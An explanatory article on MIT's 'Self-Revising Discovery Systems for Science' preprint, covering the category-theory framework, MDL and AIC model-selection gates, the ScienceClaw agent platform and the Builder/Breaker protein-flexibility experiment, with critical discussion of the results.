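# MIT's category-theoretic AI scientist and its definition of scientific discovery

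## The announcement and the ideas needed to follow it

Fiona Y. Wang and Markus J. Buehler, of the Laboratory for Atomistic and Molecular Mechanics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted the preprint *Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science* on 31 May 2026. The paper proposes a mathematical definition of scientific discovery and applies it to two of their own AI systems. On 5 June Buehler announced the work on X as an AI scientist, meaning a system of AI agents that carries out several steps of research, such as proposing, computing, testing and reporting. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that calls tools and chooses its own next step. Buehler conceived the project, wrote the first draft and developed Builder/Breaker, in which one agent revises a model of protein flexibility while another picks proteins likely to defeat it. Wang developed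 CategoryScienceClaw, a record-keeping layer for a larger platform of research agents, and ran its case studies, the main one of which concerns a network of fibers.

Wang and Buehler claim that changing a vocabulary differs in kind from answering a question within it, and that only a change that survives a check counts as discovery. A research system's "vocabulary" is the kinds of thing it can record and the operations it can perform on them. They hold that existing AI scientists are very good at recombining and optimising inside a fixed vocabulary, while the steps that matter most in science often add a new variable, tool or test to it. The idea has a long history in the philosophy of science, including Karl Popper's work on refutation, Thomas Kuhn's on changes of paradigm, and Imre Lakatos's on research programmes that shift under pressure from anomalies. Wang and Buehler draw on this work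 to ask a narrower, practical question about how an artificial system can record, verify and reuse the moment when evidence forces its vocabulary to change.

### Retrieval, search and discovery

Their example is a researcher who studies how proteins respond to force. She starts with a protein's sequence, obtains its three-dimensional structure, and works out which parts are close together. She then models those contacts as an elastic network and compares the network's predicted flexibility with measurements. Next, she forms a hypothesis about which parts dominate the response, picks another protein that should be a hard test of the hypothesis, and revises her model.

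Suppose her model is based on local softness, the idea that a part of the protein moves a lot when its immediate surroundings hold it loosely. The model may work well on compact proteins but fail on proteins with a hinge, where large sections swing against each other. Movement in those proteins depends on softness in a motion of the whole molecule, and her model has no term for that.

She can still fetch the structure of one more protein from a public archive, which is *retrieval* because it adds an object of a kind her work already has a place for. She can also adjust a coefficient, add a threshold or try another combination of the quantities she already uses, all of which are *search*. A long and clever search can find a formula nobody has seen, but it can never do better than the best formula her present vocabulary can express. *Discovery*, in Wang and Buehler's sense, begins when she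 brings in a quantity or an operation that the vocabulary lacked, and it is complete only when the evidence supports the addition.

That last condition matters because anyone can invent a term. Wang and Buehler therefore give every research system a *gate*, the rule for deciding whether to accept a proposed artifact or model. The gate is part of what they call a *regime*, which also includes the list of types and operations, the rules for building models and, in some systems, a way of measuring how long a description is. Unlike retrieval and search, discovery changes the regime.

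### A database as a category

An *artifact* is any recorded product of research, such as a data file, a model, a figure or a claim. Each artifact has a declared type, and each operation has declared input and output types. A system of this sort preserves its growing stock of artifacts, rather than a chat transcript or the internal state of a language model. Wang and Buehler describe this stock with category theory, a branch of mathematics that Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane invented in the 1940s to compare topology with algebra. The relevant part is easiest to see in a database.

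Fong and Spivak (2018), in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*, describe a database as a system of interlocking tables. Each row has a unique label, which stands in the leftmost column, and the entries in the other columns can point to rows of the same table or of another one. For research records, a table is a type, a row is an artifact, and a column that points to another table is an operation. Here is a database with two protein chains and their two contact graphs:

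| PDBChain | build |
|---|---|
| 4AKE | G₁ |
| 1AKE | G₂ |

| ContactGraph |
|---|
| G₁ |
| G₂ |

4AKE and 1AKE are the Protein Data Bank entries for the open and closed shapes of one enzyme, adenylate kinase. A contact graph is a network that links the parts of a chain that lie close together, and "build" is the operation that makes such a graph from a chain. The one-column table is there because the database might also hold a contact graph that came from somewhere else and that no chain in the first table points to.

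Take away the rows and a plan remains: two types and one operation between them. This plan is the *schema*, and it is a category. As Spivak (2013), in *Category Theory for Scientists*, defines it, a category consists of

- a collection of objects;
- for any two objects A and B, a set of arrows (the technical word is "morphisms") from A to B;
- for each object A, an identity arrow id_A from A to itself;
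- a rule of composition, which turns an arrow f: A → B and an arrow g: B → C into one arrow g ∘ f: A → C, "first f, then g".

Composition follows two laws. Composing with an identity changes nothing, so f ∘ id_A = f and id_B ∘ f = f. The grouping of a longer chain makes no difference, so (h ∘ g) ∘ f = h ∘ (g ∘ f).

The example has two objects, PDBChain and ContactGraph, and three arrows. Two are the identity arrows, and the third is build: PDBChain → ContactGraph. No arrow goes from ContactGraph to PDBChain because the schema contains no operation that recovers a chain from its graph.

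To turn a drawing of dots and arrows into a category, you have to add the identities and the composites. Wang and Buehler's diagram has a third type, SymbolicDAG, which is a formula stored as a network of steps, and an operation "fit" from ContactGraph to SymbolicDAG. The category then has six arrows: three identities, build, fit, and the composite fit ∘ build, which goes directly from a chain to a formula. Any category that includes build and fit therefore also includes the pipeline that runs them in sequence. The first researcher to run that pipeline has done something new, but has not added anything to the vocabulary.

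A *functor*, which is a map between categories, adds the rows back in. A functor F from C to D assigns to each object A of C an object F(A) of D, and to each arrow f: A → B an arrow F(f): F(A) → F(B). It must preserve identities, F(id_A) = id_F(A), and composition, F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f). Sets form a category, **Set**, with functions as the arrows. A *set-valued functor* is a functor from some category into **Set**. On a schema, it fills in the tables by assigning each type a set of artifacts and each operation a function between those sets. For the two chains, the functor I consists of the following.

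- I(PDBChain) = {4AKE, 1AKE}
- I(ContactGraph) = {G₁, G₂}
- I(build) sends 4AKE to G₁ and 1AKE to G₂
- I(id_PDBChain) sends 4AKE to 4AKE and 1AKE to 1AKE
- I(id_ContactGraph) sends G₁ to G₁ and G₂ to G₂

The laws hold here. Doing nothing to 4AKE and then building gives G₁, the same result as building alone, and the other cases work the same way. Spivak's *Functorial Data Migration* (2010) already states the general idea: "database schemas as categories, database instances as functors". Wang and Buehler call a functor of this kind an *artifact state* or, mathematically, a copresheaf.

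The functor laws become useful when a schema contains equations, though they look like a formality in so small an example. Fong and Spivak use a company database with the rule that every department's secretary works in that department. As an equation between arrows, the rule is WorksIn ∘ Secr = id_Department, which means that going from a department to its secretary, and then to the department where the secretary works, must lead back to the original department. In their table, the secretary of Sales is Alan, who works in Sales. If someone moved Alan to IT but left him as secretary of Sales, the tables would no longer be a functor on that schema, so requiring a functor to preserve composition is enough to enforce the rule.

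A function needs a value for every input. If nobody has built the contact graph for a third chain yet, its cell in the table is blank and "build" is no longer a function. Laboratories normally have unfinished work, and Wang and Buehler allow for this by letting operations be partial functions or relations where necessary. They treat the complete table as the clean base case.

Retrieval adds a row. Search follows existing columns, possibly in new combinations, and adds the resulting rows to existing tables. Discovery adds a table or a column, or changes the rules for accepting rows, and the old data must then be mapped into the new schema. But what counts as discovery depends on how the designer first set up the tables. A formula of a new kind needs a new table if each kind has its own, but only a new row if one broad table holds every kind.

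### Provenance

*Provenance* is the record of which artifacts and operations produced each artifact. In the example, the entry for G₁ lists 4AKE as its parent and "build" as the operation, and the entry for G₂ lists 1AKE and the same operation. The schema has one "build" arrow, but the provenance record has two, one for each time someone ran the operation. In longer pipelines, the record becomes a graph that a reader can follow from a published claim back to the raw data. Many artifacts have more than one parent, such as a formula fitted to both graphs at once, so the MIT software stores a list of parents with each artifact.

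Wang and Buehler regard this record as part of what separates a scientific claim from a fluent answer. The record makes a claim open to inspection, but a mistaken calculation can have as complete a record as a correct one. Telling good models from bad therefore depends on the gate.

### Two ways to charge for complexity

A gate based only on how well a model fits would accept almost any addition. For any n points with different x-values, some polynomial of degree n − 1 or less passes through all of them, but it usually fits a second sample from the same source badly because it has fitted the noise in the first. The gates in the two MIT experiments use standard remedies for this problem, minimum description length (MDL) in the protein system and the Akaike information criterion (AIC) in the fiber-network study.

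MDL treats learning as compression. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares strings of 10,000 binary digits. One that repeats 0001 over and over has a very short description, namely a program that prints 0001 two and a half thousand times. For a string of coin tosses there is almost certainly nothing much shorter than the string itself. Any regularity that a model captures shortens the description of the data, but the description of the model takes up room too. The rule, in its oldest and simplest form, is to choose the model M that makes the total for the data D smallest:

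L(M, D) = L(M) + L(D | M)

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to state the data for someone who already has the model. When the model assigns probabilities, L(D | M) = −log₂ P(D | M), so the data takes fewer bits to state when the model makes it more likely. For a polynomial, L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the coefficients, and L(D | M) is the number needed to write down the errors.

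AIC has a different origin. According to *Model selection for hybrid dynamical systems via sparse regression*, Akaike began from a 1951 measure of the information lost between reality and a model's predictions, and found that he could estimate the relative loss from the likelihood and the number of free parameters alone:

AIC = 2k − 2ℓ

In this formula, k is the number of fitted parameters, and ℓ is the natural logarithm of the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the data with its best-fitting parameter values. A lower score is better. Each parameter adds two to the score, so an extra parameter is worth including only if it improves the fit enough to offset that increase.

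Sutherland, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Practical advice on variable selection and reporting using Akaike information criterion*, give an example in which it does not. They simulated 150 observations of a quantity that depends on one variable, X₁, and has nothing to do with another, X₂. Then they fitted a model with X₁ alone and a model with both. The plain formula gives:

| Model | k | ℓ | 2k | −2ℓ | AIC |
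|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 3 | −368.05 | 6 | 736.10 | 742.10 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 4 | −367.97 | 8 | 735.94 | 743.94 |

The smaller model's three parameters are an intercept, a slope and the size of the noise. Sutherland and colleagues report scores of 742.27 and 744.22, which match the formula with the usual small-sample correction. The useless variable improves the fit, as an extra variable nearly always does by chance. The better fit lowers the score by 0.16, but the extra parameter raises it by 2, so the smaller model scores better. MDL also favors the smaller model under any sensible code. The gain of 0.08 in the natural log of the likelihood shortens the description of the data by about 0.12 bits, so the larger model's total description is longer if the fourth parameter takes even one more bit to encode.

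Both scores can pick the wrong model. When Sutherland and colleagues repeated the simulation a thousand times, the model with the useless variable scored best in 12.8 per cent of the runs. For one extra parameter and a large sample, choosing by AIC amounts to a significance test at p = 0.157, much laxer than the usual 0.05. Rejecting the larger model doesn't prove it wrong, either. In *Mathematical modelling and time series clustering of Mpox outbreak*, an epidemic model without a latent stage scored 1107.68 and one with a latent stage scored 1110.65, so the simpler model won with the lower score. Mpox may still have a latent stage, but including one did not improve the fit to these case counts enough to offset the penalty for a more complex model.

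The scores are also relative. They rank only the candidates entered, on the same data, so a poor model can easily beat a worse one. Even a large margin can mislead, because it is easy to get with clean data. For a least-squares fit to N data points, AIC takes the form N ln(RSS/N) + 2(p + 1), where RSS is the sum of the squared errors, p is the number of fitted coefficients and the extra 1 accounts for the noise. Halving the squared error therefore lowers the score by about 0.69N, or 35 units for fifty points.

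One problem with MDL is that L(M) depends on the code. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, so the simple two-part version is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". Later versions remove much of the arbitrariness by measuring how many different data patterns a family of models could fit. They also account for differences in flexibility that a parameter count misses. Stevens' and Fechner's laws, which relate the strength of a stimulus to the sensation it causes, have two free parameters each, so AIC penalises them equally. But when researchers generated small samples from Fechner's law, Stevens' law fitted better in 67 per cent of them because it is more flexible. The gate in the MIT protein experiment uses the two-part version, so its gains in bits depend partly on the code its designer chose for formulas.

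## From category theory for materials to swarms of research agents, 2011 to March 2026

Buehler's group began using category theory about fifteen years before the 2026 paper, to solve a problem in materials science. Spider silk, tendon and the cornea are made from the same twenty amino acids but behave very differently. Buehler attributed the differences to how the parts fit together at many scales, and he wanted to describe these arrangements precisely enough to compare materials. He worked on this with David Spivak, then a postdoc in MIT's mathematics department, and Tristan Giesa, a graduate student. Spivak writes that the many materials examples in his textbook show how much the collaboration shaped his thinking.

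### Ologs

Their tool was the *olog* (short for "ontology log"), a concept diagram that is also a category. Each box names a kind of thing, such as "a protein", and each arrow names a function from one kind to another, such as "has" from "a protein" to "a genetic code". An olog is in effect a database schema with English labels. *Universality-Diversity Paradigm* (Cranford and Buehler, 2012) defines the state of an olog as a set-valued functor. Wang and Buehler define an artifact state the same way fourteen years later.

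*Category theoretic analysis of hierarchical protein materials and social networks* (Spivak, Giesa and colleagues, 2011) uses an olog to compare two protein filaments under tension. It reduces each filament to "bricks" (stretches of the protein chain) and "glue" (the clusters of hydrogen bonds between them). Unlike an amyloid fibril, an alpha helix also has a "lifeline", a slack length of chain that still connects the bricks after the glue breaks. A filament counts as ductile if it stretches much further than its glue before it fails, and as brittle if it fails at about the same extension as its glue.

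The olog then has an arrow from "system with a lifeline" to "ductile system". This arrow is a hypothesis from earlier simulations of the two proteins. The olog makes the hypothesis precise, but much of it already follows from the definition of a lifeline as a connector that takes over when the glue fails and holds for far longer.

Spivak and colleagues drew the same boxes and arrows for a group of people who text their nearest neighbors and work together on a task. The two ologs are isomorphic, meaning that every box and arrow in one matches exactly one in the other. Later in 2011, Giesa, Spivak and Buehler compared spider silk with music. According to MIT News, they matched an amino acid with a sound wave, and a beta-sheet nanocomposite (a repeating structure in the silk) with a riff. Giesa pointed out that silk survives a defect much as a harmonic sequence survives the loss of a chord.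 In a follow-up that MIT News covered in 2012, the group worked with a composer while making and testing variants of a silk-like material.

An isomorphism of this kind holds between two diagrams drawn by the same people, who chose which features of silk and music to include. The match is only as informative as those choices. Spivak recalled at the time that category theory had once carried theorems from algebra into geometry, and said it remained to be seen whether the silk olog would do anything as striking.

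### Replacing a building block

In the next paper, *Category Theory Based Solution for the Building Block Replacement Problem*, Giesa, Spivak and Buehler (2012) used the diagrams to study when an engineer can replace a scarce or expensive component with others and keep the behavior of the whole material. Their everyday example is a speaker who can't use the word "home" and instead says "the place where I sleep and meet my family".

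They worked through the problem for a fruit salad and a laminated composite, which share one olog. In both cases, each constituent of the mixture has a list of five properties, and the mixture has its own list. For fruit, the properties are the five basic tastes. A database query can find any recorded salad that tastes like the original and contains no banana. If there is none, someone has to calculate a new recipe.

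The original salad is 20 per cent banana, 60 per cent apple, 10 per cent papaya and 10 per cent lemon. Bananas run out and tomatoes become available, so the new salad starts as half papaya and half tomato. Giesa and colleagues used least squares to calculate how much apple and lemon to add, and got 0.14 parts apple and 0.10 parts lemon for each part of the papaya and tomato mixture. The resulting tastes are as follows.

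| | Umami | Sweet | Sour | Bitter | Salty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original salad | 2.4 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Papaya and tomato | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| After adding apple and lemon | 7.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 0.7 |

The sourness is now nearly right, but papaya and tomato are far too savory, and no fruit has negative umami to offset this. The distance from the original taste falls only from 5.82 to 5.28. Even the best available recipe is a poor one, which the olog does not show without the arithmetic.

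For the laminate, the arrow from a mixture to its properties stands for elasticity theory instead of a weighted average. The engineer may use only three of the five materials, and the calculation assigns them 51.7, 32.5 and 15.8 per cent of the thickness. The olog records that some function leads from the mixture to its properties, but the physics has to come from elsewhere. The group continued this work with Matriarch, a 2015 program. According to MIT News, it builds protein structures from blocks and passes them to simulation software so that an engineer can study the effect of a substitution.

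### Moving data to a new schema

Giesa and colleagues also wrote that when an olog turns out to be too simple, researchers can extend it and move the old data to the new version. The method for moving the data comes from Spivak's *Functorial Data Migration*, and it matters more to the 2026 framework than the rest of this early work.

A translation F from an old schema to a new one sends each old table to a new table and each old column to a path of new columns, and it must respect any equations between paths. In Spivak's example, one old table gives social security numbers and names for Bob Smith, Sue Smith and Alice Jones. Another gives names and salaries for Alice Jones, Sam Miller, Sue Smith and Carl Pratt. The new schema has a single table with columns for number, first name, last name and salary, and F sends both old tables to it. This translation gives three ways to move data:

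- The pullback, Δ_F, runs backwards. It takes data in the new table and splits it into the two old ones.
- The right pushforward, Π_F, joins the old tables where their names match, which leaves two rows, for Sue Smith and Alice Jones.
- The left pushforward, Σ_F, stacks the old tables and produces seven rows. Bob Smith has no recorded salary, so that cell receives a new placeholder, "T1-001.Salary".

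Here Σ_F keeps every record and involves no guesswork. Alice Jones has two rows because the schema doesn't require the two records to describe the same person. Category theorists call Σ_F the left Kan extension along F, and Wang and Buehler use it to transfer a research system's old artifacts to a revised schema. Giesa and colleagues had used Δ_F and Π_F to search for replacement materials. In their work, a person decided when to extend an olog and what to add.

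### The first agent systems

The group's agent systems began with protein design. In ProtAgents (2024), Alireza Ghafarollahi and Buehler had a team of language-model agents plan the work, look up background knowledge, generate new proteins and analyse them. One agent criticised the plans, and the system checked the proteins using structure prediction and physics-based calculations.

SciAgents, which Ghafarollahi and Buehler published in *Advanced Materials* in 2025, wrote research proposals automatically. Its agents took a path between two concepts in a large graph of scientific knowledge and proposed a hypothesis that connected them. A critic agent reviewed the proposal and a literature search checked its novelty, but neither could show that a proposed material would work.

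Sparks (2025), by the same two researchers, covered the whole cycle from hypothesis through testing and revision to a written report. Some agents generated ideas and others criticised them, and computational experiments supplied the evidence. One result was that proteins rich in beta sheets need more force to unfold than helical ones once the chain is longer than about 80 amino acids.

### ScienceClaw and Infinite

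In *Autonomous Agents Coordinating Distributed Discovery Through Emergent Artifact Exchange*, Wang, Marom and colleagues (2026) wanted a lasting community of agents rather than a single pipeline. They built two connected systems. ScienceClaw runs the agents and their tools, and Infinite is a public forum where the agents post findings.

Each agent has a profile that lists its interests, preferred tools and style of reasoning. A language model, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 in this work, uses the profile and a research question to pick up to five *skills* to run in sequence. Each skill is a program with a standard input and output format that performs a task such as searching the medical literature, predicting a protein structure or fitting a statistical model. The registry held over 300 skills in March 2026, including 110 for machine learning and statistics. The sequence isn't fixed in advance,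 so a genomics agent and a chemistry agent can run different skills on the same question.

Every run of a skill produces an artifact with a unique identifier, a type from a controlled vocabulary, the identifiers of its parent artifacts, and a hash (a fingerprint that changes if the data are altered). Artifacts cannot be changed, so a later analysis produces a new one.

The agents coordinate without a planner. An agent that has combined several results can attach up to two *needs* to the new artifact, each of which names a type of data, a search term and a reason. A shared index lists the open needs, and a component called the ArtifactReactor ranks those that an agent's skills can meet by a "pressure" score:

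pressure = 2.0 · novelty + 1.0 · centrality + 0.5 · depth + 0.2 · age

Novelty is 1/(1 + c), where c is the number of times agents have already met the need. Centrality counts similar needs in the same investigation, and depth counts the steps from the artifact back to the start of its chain. Age is the logarithm of one plus the waiting time in minutes.

Suppose three agents need data on the same protein, nobody has supplied any, the artifact is two steps deep and the request is an hour old. With natural logarithms, the score is 2 + 3 + 1 + 0.82 = 6.82. If five agents needed the data and others had already supplied some twice, the score would be 0.67 + 5 + 1 + 0.82 = 7.49. A popular question can therefore outrank one that nobody has answered, because novelty contributes at most 2 points while centrality has no upper limit. Waiting does little to correct this, since a week adds only 1.84 points.

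Agents can also react to data without a request. The ArtifactReactor treats an artifact and a skill as compatible if they share at least one field name. It can merge compatible artifacts from several agents, run the skill on the result, and list all of them as parents of the new artifact. However, a shared name is weak evidence that two tools use it for the same thing. If the merged artifacts differ on a field's value, the newest value overwrites the others, which can hide a disagreement that a scientist would want to see.

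Another component, the ArtifactMutator, does check for disagreements. It monitors the graph linking artifacts to their parents. If an artifact has had no children for more than three cycles, the mutator splits its data between two new artifacts, which gives other agents more to react to. It merges siblings that share more than 70 per cent of their fields. When siblings give different values for the same field, it attaches one to another parent or merges them. The graph also stores these thresholds as artifacts, and they change randomly in response to how much conflict and redundancy the mutator finds.

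Every six hours, each agent reads the forum, picks a gap, investigates it and posts the result. A post has separate fields for the hypothesis, method, findings, data sources and open questions, along with the graph of artifacts behind it. Other agents can comment, vote, or link their own posts to it as citing, contradicting, extending or replicating it. This feedback creates new needs, which influence what the agents do next. A person can also redirect an agent with a question, which goes to the top of the agent's queue.

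New agents must show that they can run the tools they claim to have, and those with enough votes can become moderators. Wang and colleagues also ask that posts combine several tools and report specific numbers with error bounds. But the software checks only the agent's credentials, posting rate and standing before it submits a post. Readers, many of whom are other agents, have to judge the science.

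### Four investigations

Wang and colleagues report four investigations. No human redirected the agents during any of them, although people prepared the reports and figures for the ceramics and resonance studies.

| Investigation | Agents | Tools | Artifacts | Artifacts that combine results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides for SSTR2 | 10 | 23 | 177 | 57 |
| Ceramics | 8 | 10 | 73 | 22 |
| Resonance | 13 | 12 | 159 | 19 |
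| Cities and grain boundaries | 9 | 23 | 52 | 25 |

The chains of artifacts were short, averaging about two steps. All the evidence came from databases, models and simulations, and none of the four investigations included a laboratory test. Wang and Buehler had used experimental validation in a 2025 paper on swarms of agents that design protein sequences.

SSTR2 is a receptor that 80 to 90 per cent of neuroendocrine tumors overproduce, and several existing drugs bind to it. The agents started from a 14-unit peptide, AGCKNFFWKTFTSC, and looked for mutations that might improve it. One group of agents examined a known structure of the receptor bound to a peptide, another aligned related peptides, and a third scored mutations with ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. They agreed that a short motif anchors the peptide to the receptor and that the first positions can vary more.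 The "optimised" candidate was MGLKNFFLKTFTSC.

Comparing the two sequences casts doubt on this candidate. The candidate replaces the tryptophan (W) just before the K and T, although every peptide in the alignment has a tryptophan there and the agents had marked that region as the most constrained. It also replaces one of the two cysteines (C) whose bond closes the natural hormone into a ring, although the same investigation recommends ring-shaped peptides for drug development. ESM-2 scores how plausible a sequence looks as a protein, not how well it binds to a receptor. The agents ran no docking or molecular dynamics simulations to estimate binding, and Wang and colleagues describe the results as hypothesis-generating.

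The ceramics search had a clearer target of a density below 5 g/cm³ and a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, above 200 GPa. Of 212 compounds with elastic data, 14 met both conditions, and 7 of those were also thermodynamically stable. The top two were boron carbide and boron suboxide, well-known superhard materials that materials scientists would expect to find. The search also found two little-studied compounds, Mg₂B₂₄C and MgB₉N, and a planning model estimated their chances of successful synthesis at 38 and 31 per cent. The aim was impact resistance, but a stiff ceramic can still shatter, and neither condition measures brittleness.

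In the resonance study, the agents described 39 vibrating structures by six features, such as how much each behaves like a stretched membrane. The set included cricket wings, engineered materials, musical instruments and eight Bach chorales. Two combinations of the features accounted for 88.6 per cent of the variation. On a map of these two combinations, the agents found a region with no engineered material and proposed a ribbed membrane to fill it. They simulated six versions, the best of which had a lowest frequency of 2,116 Hz and nine vibration modes in the target band of 2 to 8 kHz.

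The membrane has about as many modes per kilohertz as a real cricket wing, which Wang and colleagues count as validation. But the agents had modelled this version on a cricket wing, which lies almost at the center of the supposedly empty region, so some resemblance was likely. The simulation does support the narrower claim that a structure of this shape would vibrate in the intended band.

The study of cities and grain boundaries returned to the kind of analogy that Buehler, Spivak and Giesa had drawn in 2011. The agents asked whether street networks grow like the boundaries between crystal grains in a metal. They found 18 papers in two groups that never cited each other, extracted 66 concepts, and matched city blocks with grains and streets with boundaries. They also wrote a six-rule grammar that generates branching patterns and can be read as describing either system.

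After simplification, corresponding nodes in the two concept networks had the same number of connections. However, each network had only seven nodes, and the agents had built both. Critic agents objected that cities and metals change on different timescales and that the analogy depended on one central link. Wang and colleagues accept these limits and claim only a "constrained formal analogy", with no shared governing equations.

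### A change with no record

The six features in the resonance study look like a new vocabulary, since they describe a cricket and a chorale in the same terms. ScienceClaw had no special way to record a new vocabulary. The artifacts that agents passed to each other had general types such as "synthesis" and "computational_analysis", which could also be given to routine work. A reader can tell which tools produced the feature map, but not whether it introduced a new kind of quantity or what evidence made that quantity necessary.

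The official vocabulary could change too. A dictionary in the code assigns an artifact type to each skill, so a programmer who adds a new kind of skill can add a new type with it. Each artifact has a version number for its format, which helps old and new data work together but doesn't record why the format changed. The mutator rearranges artifacts without adding types. Wang and colleagues describe neither a test that a new type must pass nor a procedure for carrying earlier results into the enlarged vocabulary. Wang and Buehler set out to supply both in May.

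## The protein experiment: one agent builds a model, another tries to break it

Builder/Breaker is the smaller of the two MIT systems. Its Builder agent revises a formula for how flexible each part of a protein is, and its Breaker agent supplies the proteins that test the formula. Buehler first described the run in "Why We Must Break the World", in press in 2026 at the journal *Integrating Materials and Manufacturing Innovation*. Wang and Buehler analyse the data from that run in terms of their framework.

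### What a B-factor measures

The formula predicts *B-factors*, numbers that crystallographers attach to the atoms in a protein structure. X-ray diffraction gives an average position for each atom, and an atom that strays from that position scatters X-rays more weakly. *How large B-factors can be in protein crystal structures* gives the relation as

B = 8π²u²

where u is the typical size of the displacement. A B-factor of 20 Å² corresponds to a displacement of about 0.5 Å, a third of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. (An ångström, Å, is a tenth of a nanometer.) Builder/Breaker uses one atom from each amino acid, the alpha carbon in the backbone. Biochemists call an amino acid in a chain a *residue*, so the data consist of one B-factor per residue.

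A B-factor is an indirect measure of flexibility because heat is only one of the things that affect it. Molecules can also sit in slightly different positions in different parts of the crystal without moving, and this static disorder raises B-factors too. Contact with neighboring molecules in the crystal can restrict a loop that would move freely in water, which lowers its B-factor.

B-factors are also inferred, through refinement, which fits an atomic model to the diffraction data. According to *Use of multiple picosecond high-mass molecular dynamics simulations to predict crystallographic B-factors*, they depend on the resolution and on the restraints the crystallographer imposes, so B-factors from two crystals are comparable only if you know how both were refined. *Structure-Based Experimental Datasets for Benchmarking Protein Simulation Force Fields* notes that some people regard them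 as "slop factors" because they absorb errors elsewhere in the model, such as a badly placed side chain. B-factors can also be too low, as in the simulated crystals of *X-ray refinement significantly underestimates the level of microscopic heterogeneity in biomolecular crystals*, where the proteins varied more than the refined values implied.

These errors are large. *B-factor accuracy in protein crystal structures* reports typical differences of about 6 to 9 Å² between crystal structures, and better resolution did not reduce them.

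Wang and Buehler deal with part of the problem by normalising the B-factors within each protein chain. They subtract the chain's average and divide by its standard deviation, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation more mobile than the chain's average. This removes differences in overall scale between crystals, but if the crystal holds a loop in place, the loop's value remains misleadingly low. No formula based only on the shape of a single chain could predict the experimental pattern perfectly, so they describe the goal as a compact structural proxy for it.

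### The Gaussian Network Model

The Builder's inputs come from the Gaussian Network Model (GNM), which Bahar, Atilgan and Erman applied in 1997 to the thermal fluctuations of proteins. The model ignores almost all the chemistry and treats a protein as beads joined by identical springs. The calculation has four steps.

1. Draw the contact graph. Two residues get a spring if their alpha carbons are less than 10 Å apart.
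2. Write the graph as a matrix Γ, the Kirchhoff matrix. The diagonal entry for a residue is its number of springs. The entry for a pair of residues is −1 if a spring joins them and 0 otherwise.
3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of Γ. Each eigenvector is a *mode*, a pattern of movement in which every residue moves in a fixed proportion to the others. Its eigenvalue λ is the stiffness of that pattern.
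4. Add up the modes to get each residue's *compliance*, or softness. If u_ik is the share of residue i in mode k, then C_i = Σ u_ik² / λ_k, where the sum runs over all modes with λ above zero.

A row of three residues, each joined only to the next, is small enough to do by hand. The middle one has two springs and the end ones have one each, so

Γ = [1, −1, 0; −1, 2, −1; 0, −1, 1]

and the modes are as follows.

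| Mode | λ | Residue 1 | Residue 2 | Residue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole row shifts | 0 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| The ends move in opposite directions | 1 | 0.707 | 0 | −0.707 |
| The middle moves against the ends | 3 | 0.408 | −0.816 | 0.408 |

The sum leaves out the first mode because it stretches no spring and so gives no information about flexibility. An end residue has compliance 0.707²/1 + 0.408²/3 = 0.556, and the middle one has 0 + 0.816²/3 = 0.222, so the ends are softer, as expected. The slowest mode (the one with the smallest λ above zero) accounts for nine tenths of an end residue's compliance. It contributes nothing to the middle residue's compliance, because the middle residue is the hinge, which stays still while the two sides swing.

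The standard theory converts compliance into a B-factor by multiplying it by constants for temperature and spring strength. Those constants drop out when Wang and Buehler normalise within each chain, so the only choice left in the basic model is the cutoff distance. *Relative Stabilities of Conserved and Non-Conserved Structures in the OB-Fold Superfamily* also uses 10 Å, but *The Intrinsic Dynamics and Unfolding Process of an Antibody Fab Fragment* uses 7.3 Å. The choice can affect the model's accuracy. *Persistent Sheaf Laplacian Analysis of Protein Flexibility* (Hayes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a fluorescent protein in which the model at 7 Å greatly overestimates the B-factors of one stretch. Increasing the cutoff to 8 Å partly corrects the error.

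### The agents and the gate

Both agents run on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort. The Breaker selects protein chains that it expects the current formula to get wrong. The Builder then proposes edits to the formula. It can start from a new seed formula, add a feature, remove one, swap one for another, or adjust a threshold.

Neither agent decides what to keep. If M is the current formula, M′ the proposed one, D the old evidence and E the Breaker's new proteins, the gate accepts M′ only when

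L(M′, D ∪ E) < L(M, D ∪ E)

where L is the total description length from the MDL rule, in bits. The system fits the coefficients of both formulas afresh to the same data before it compares them. This pairing is important because a difficult protein makes every formula look worse, and the gate should penalise a formula only for doing worse than its rival.

Wang and Buehler don't state how they convert errors into bits, but their totals match the usual choice, which treats each residue's error as an independent draw from a bell curve. The final formula and its data take 2,016.5 bits, of which 59 are for the formula, so the data take 1.67 bits per residue. The formula leaves 59 per cent of the variation unexplained, for which the bell-curve code also gives ½ log₂(2πe × 0.59) = 1.67 bits per residue.

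Over the whole run, the gate accepted 25 of 388 proposals (6.4 per cent). It accepted 21 per cent of seeds and 11 per cent of swaps but only 3 per cent of additions. An accepted addition lengthened the formula by 33.9 bits on average and saved 50.3 bits on the data. An accepted removal shortened the formula by 27.4 bits and worsened the fit by only 3.9 bits, so removal was one of the more effective moves.

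A new feature adds a roughly constant number of bits to the model's description, but the bits it saves in encoding the data increase with the amount of data. Under the bell-curve code, a feature that adds 33.9 bits must reduce the squared error by about 32 per cent to offset them when there are 122 residues, but by only about 4 per cent when there are 1,171. The gate therefore required a smaller reduction in error as the run went on, which is reasonable only if each extra residue is a separate piece of evidence.

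### Four stages

The Breaker's proteins came in four batches. In the table, R² is the share of variation in the normalised B-factors that the accepted formula explains. The gain is how many bits better that formula did than the previous one on the same data.

| Stage | New evidence | Residues so far | R² | Formula length (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Compact proteins | 122 | 0.48 | 44 | |
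| 1 | Flexible chain ends | 263 | 0.68 | about 83 | 9.0 |
| 2 | Hinges and moving domains | 691 | 0.54 | about 69 | 37.3 |
| 3 | A mixed set | 1,171 | 0.41 | 59 | 54.3 |

The lengths for stages 1 and 2 follow from the reported changes of +39.1 and −14.4 bits.

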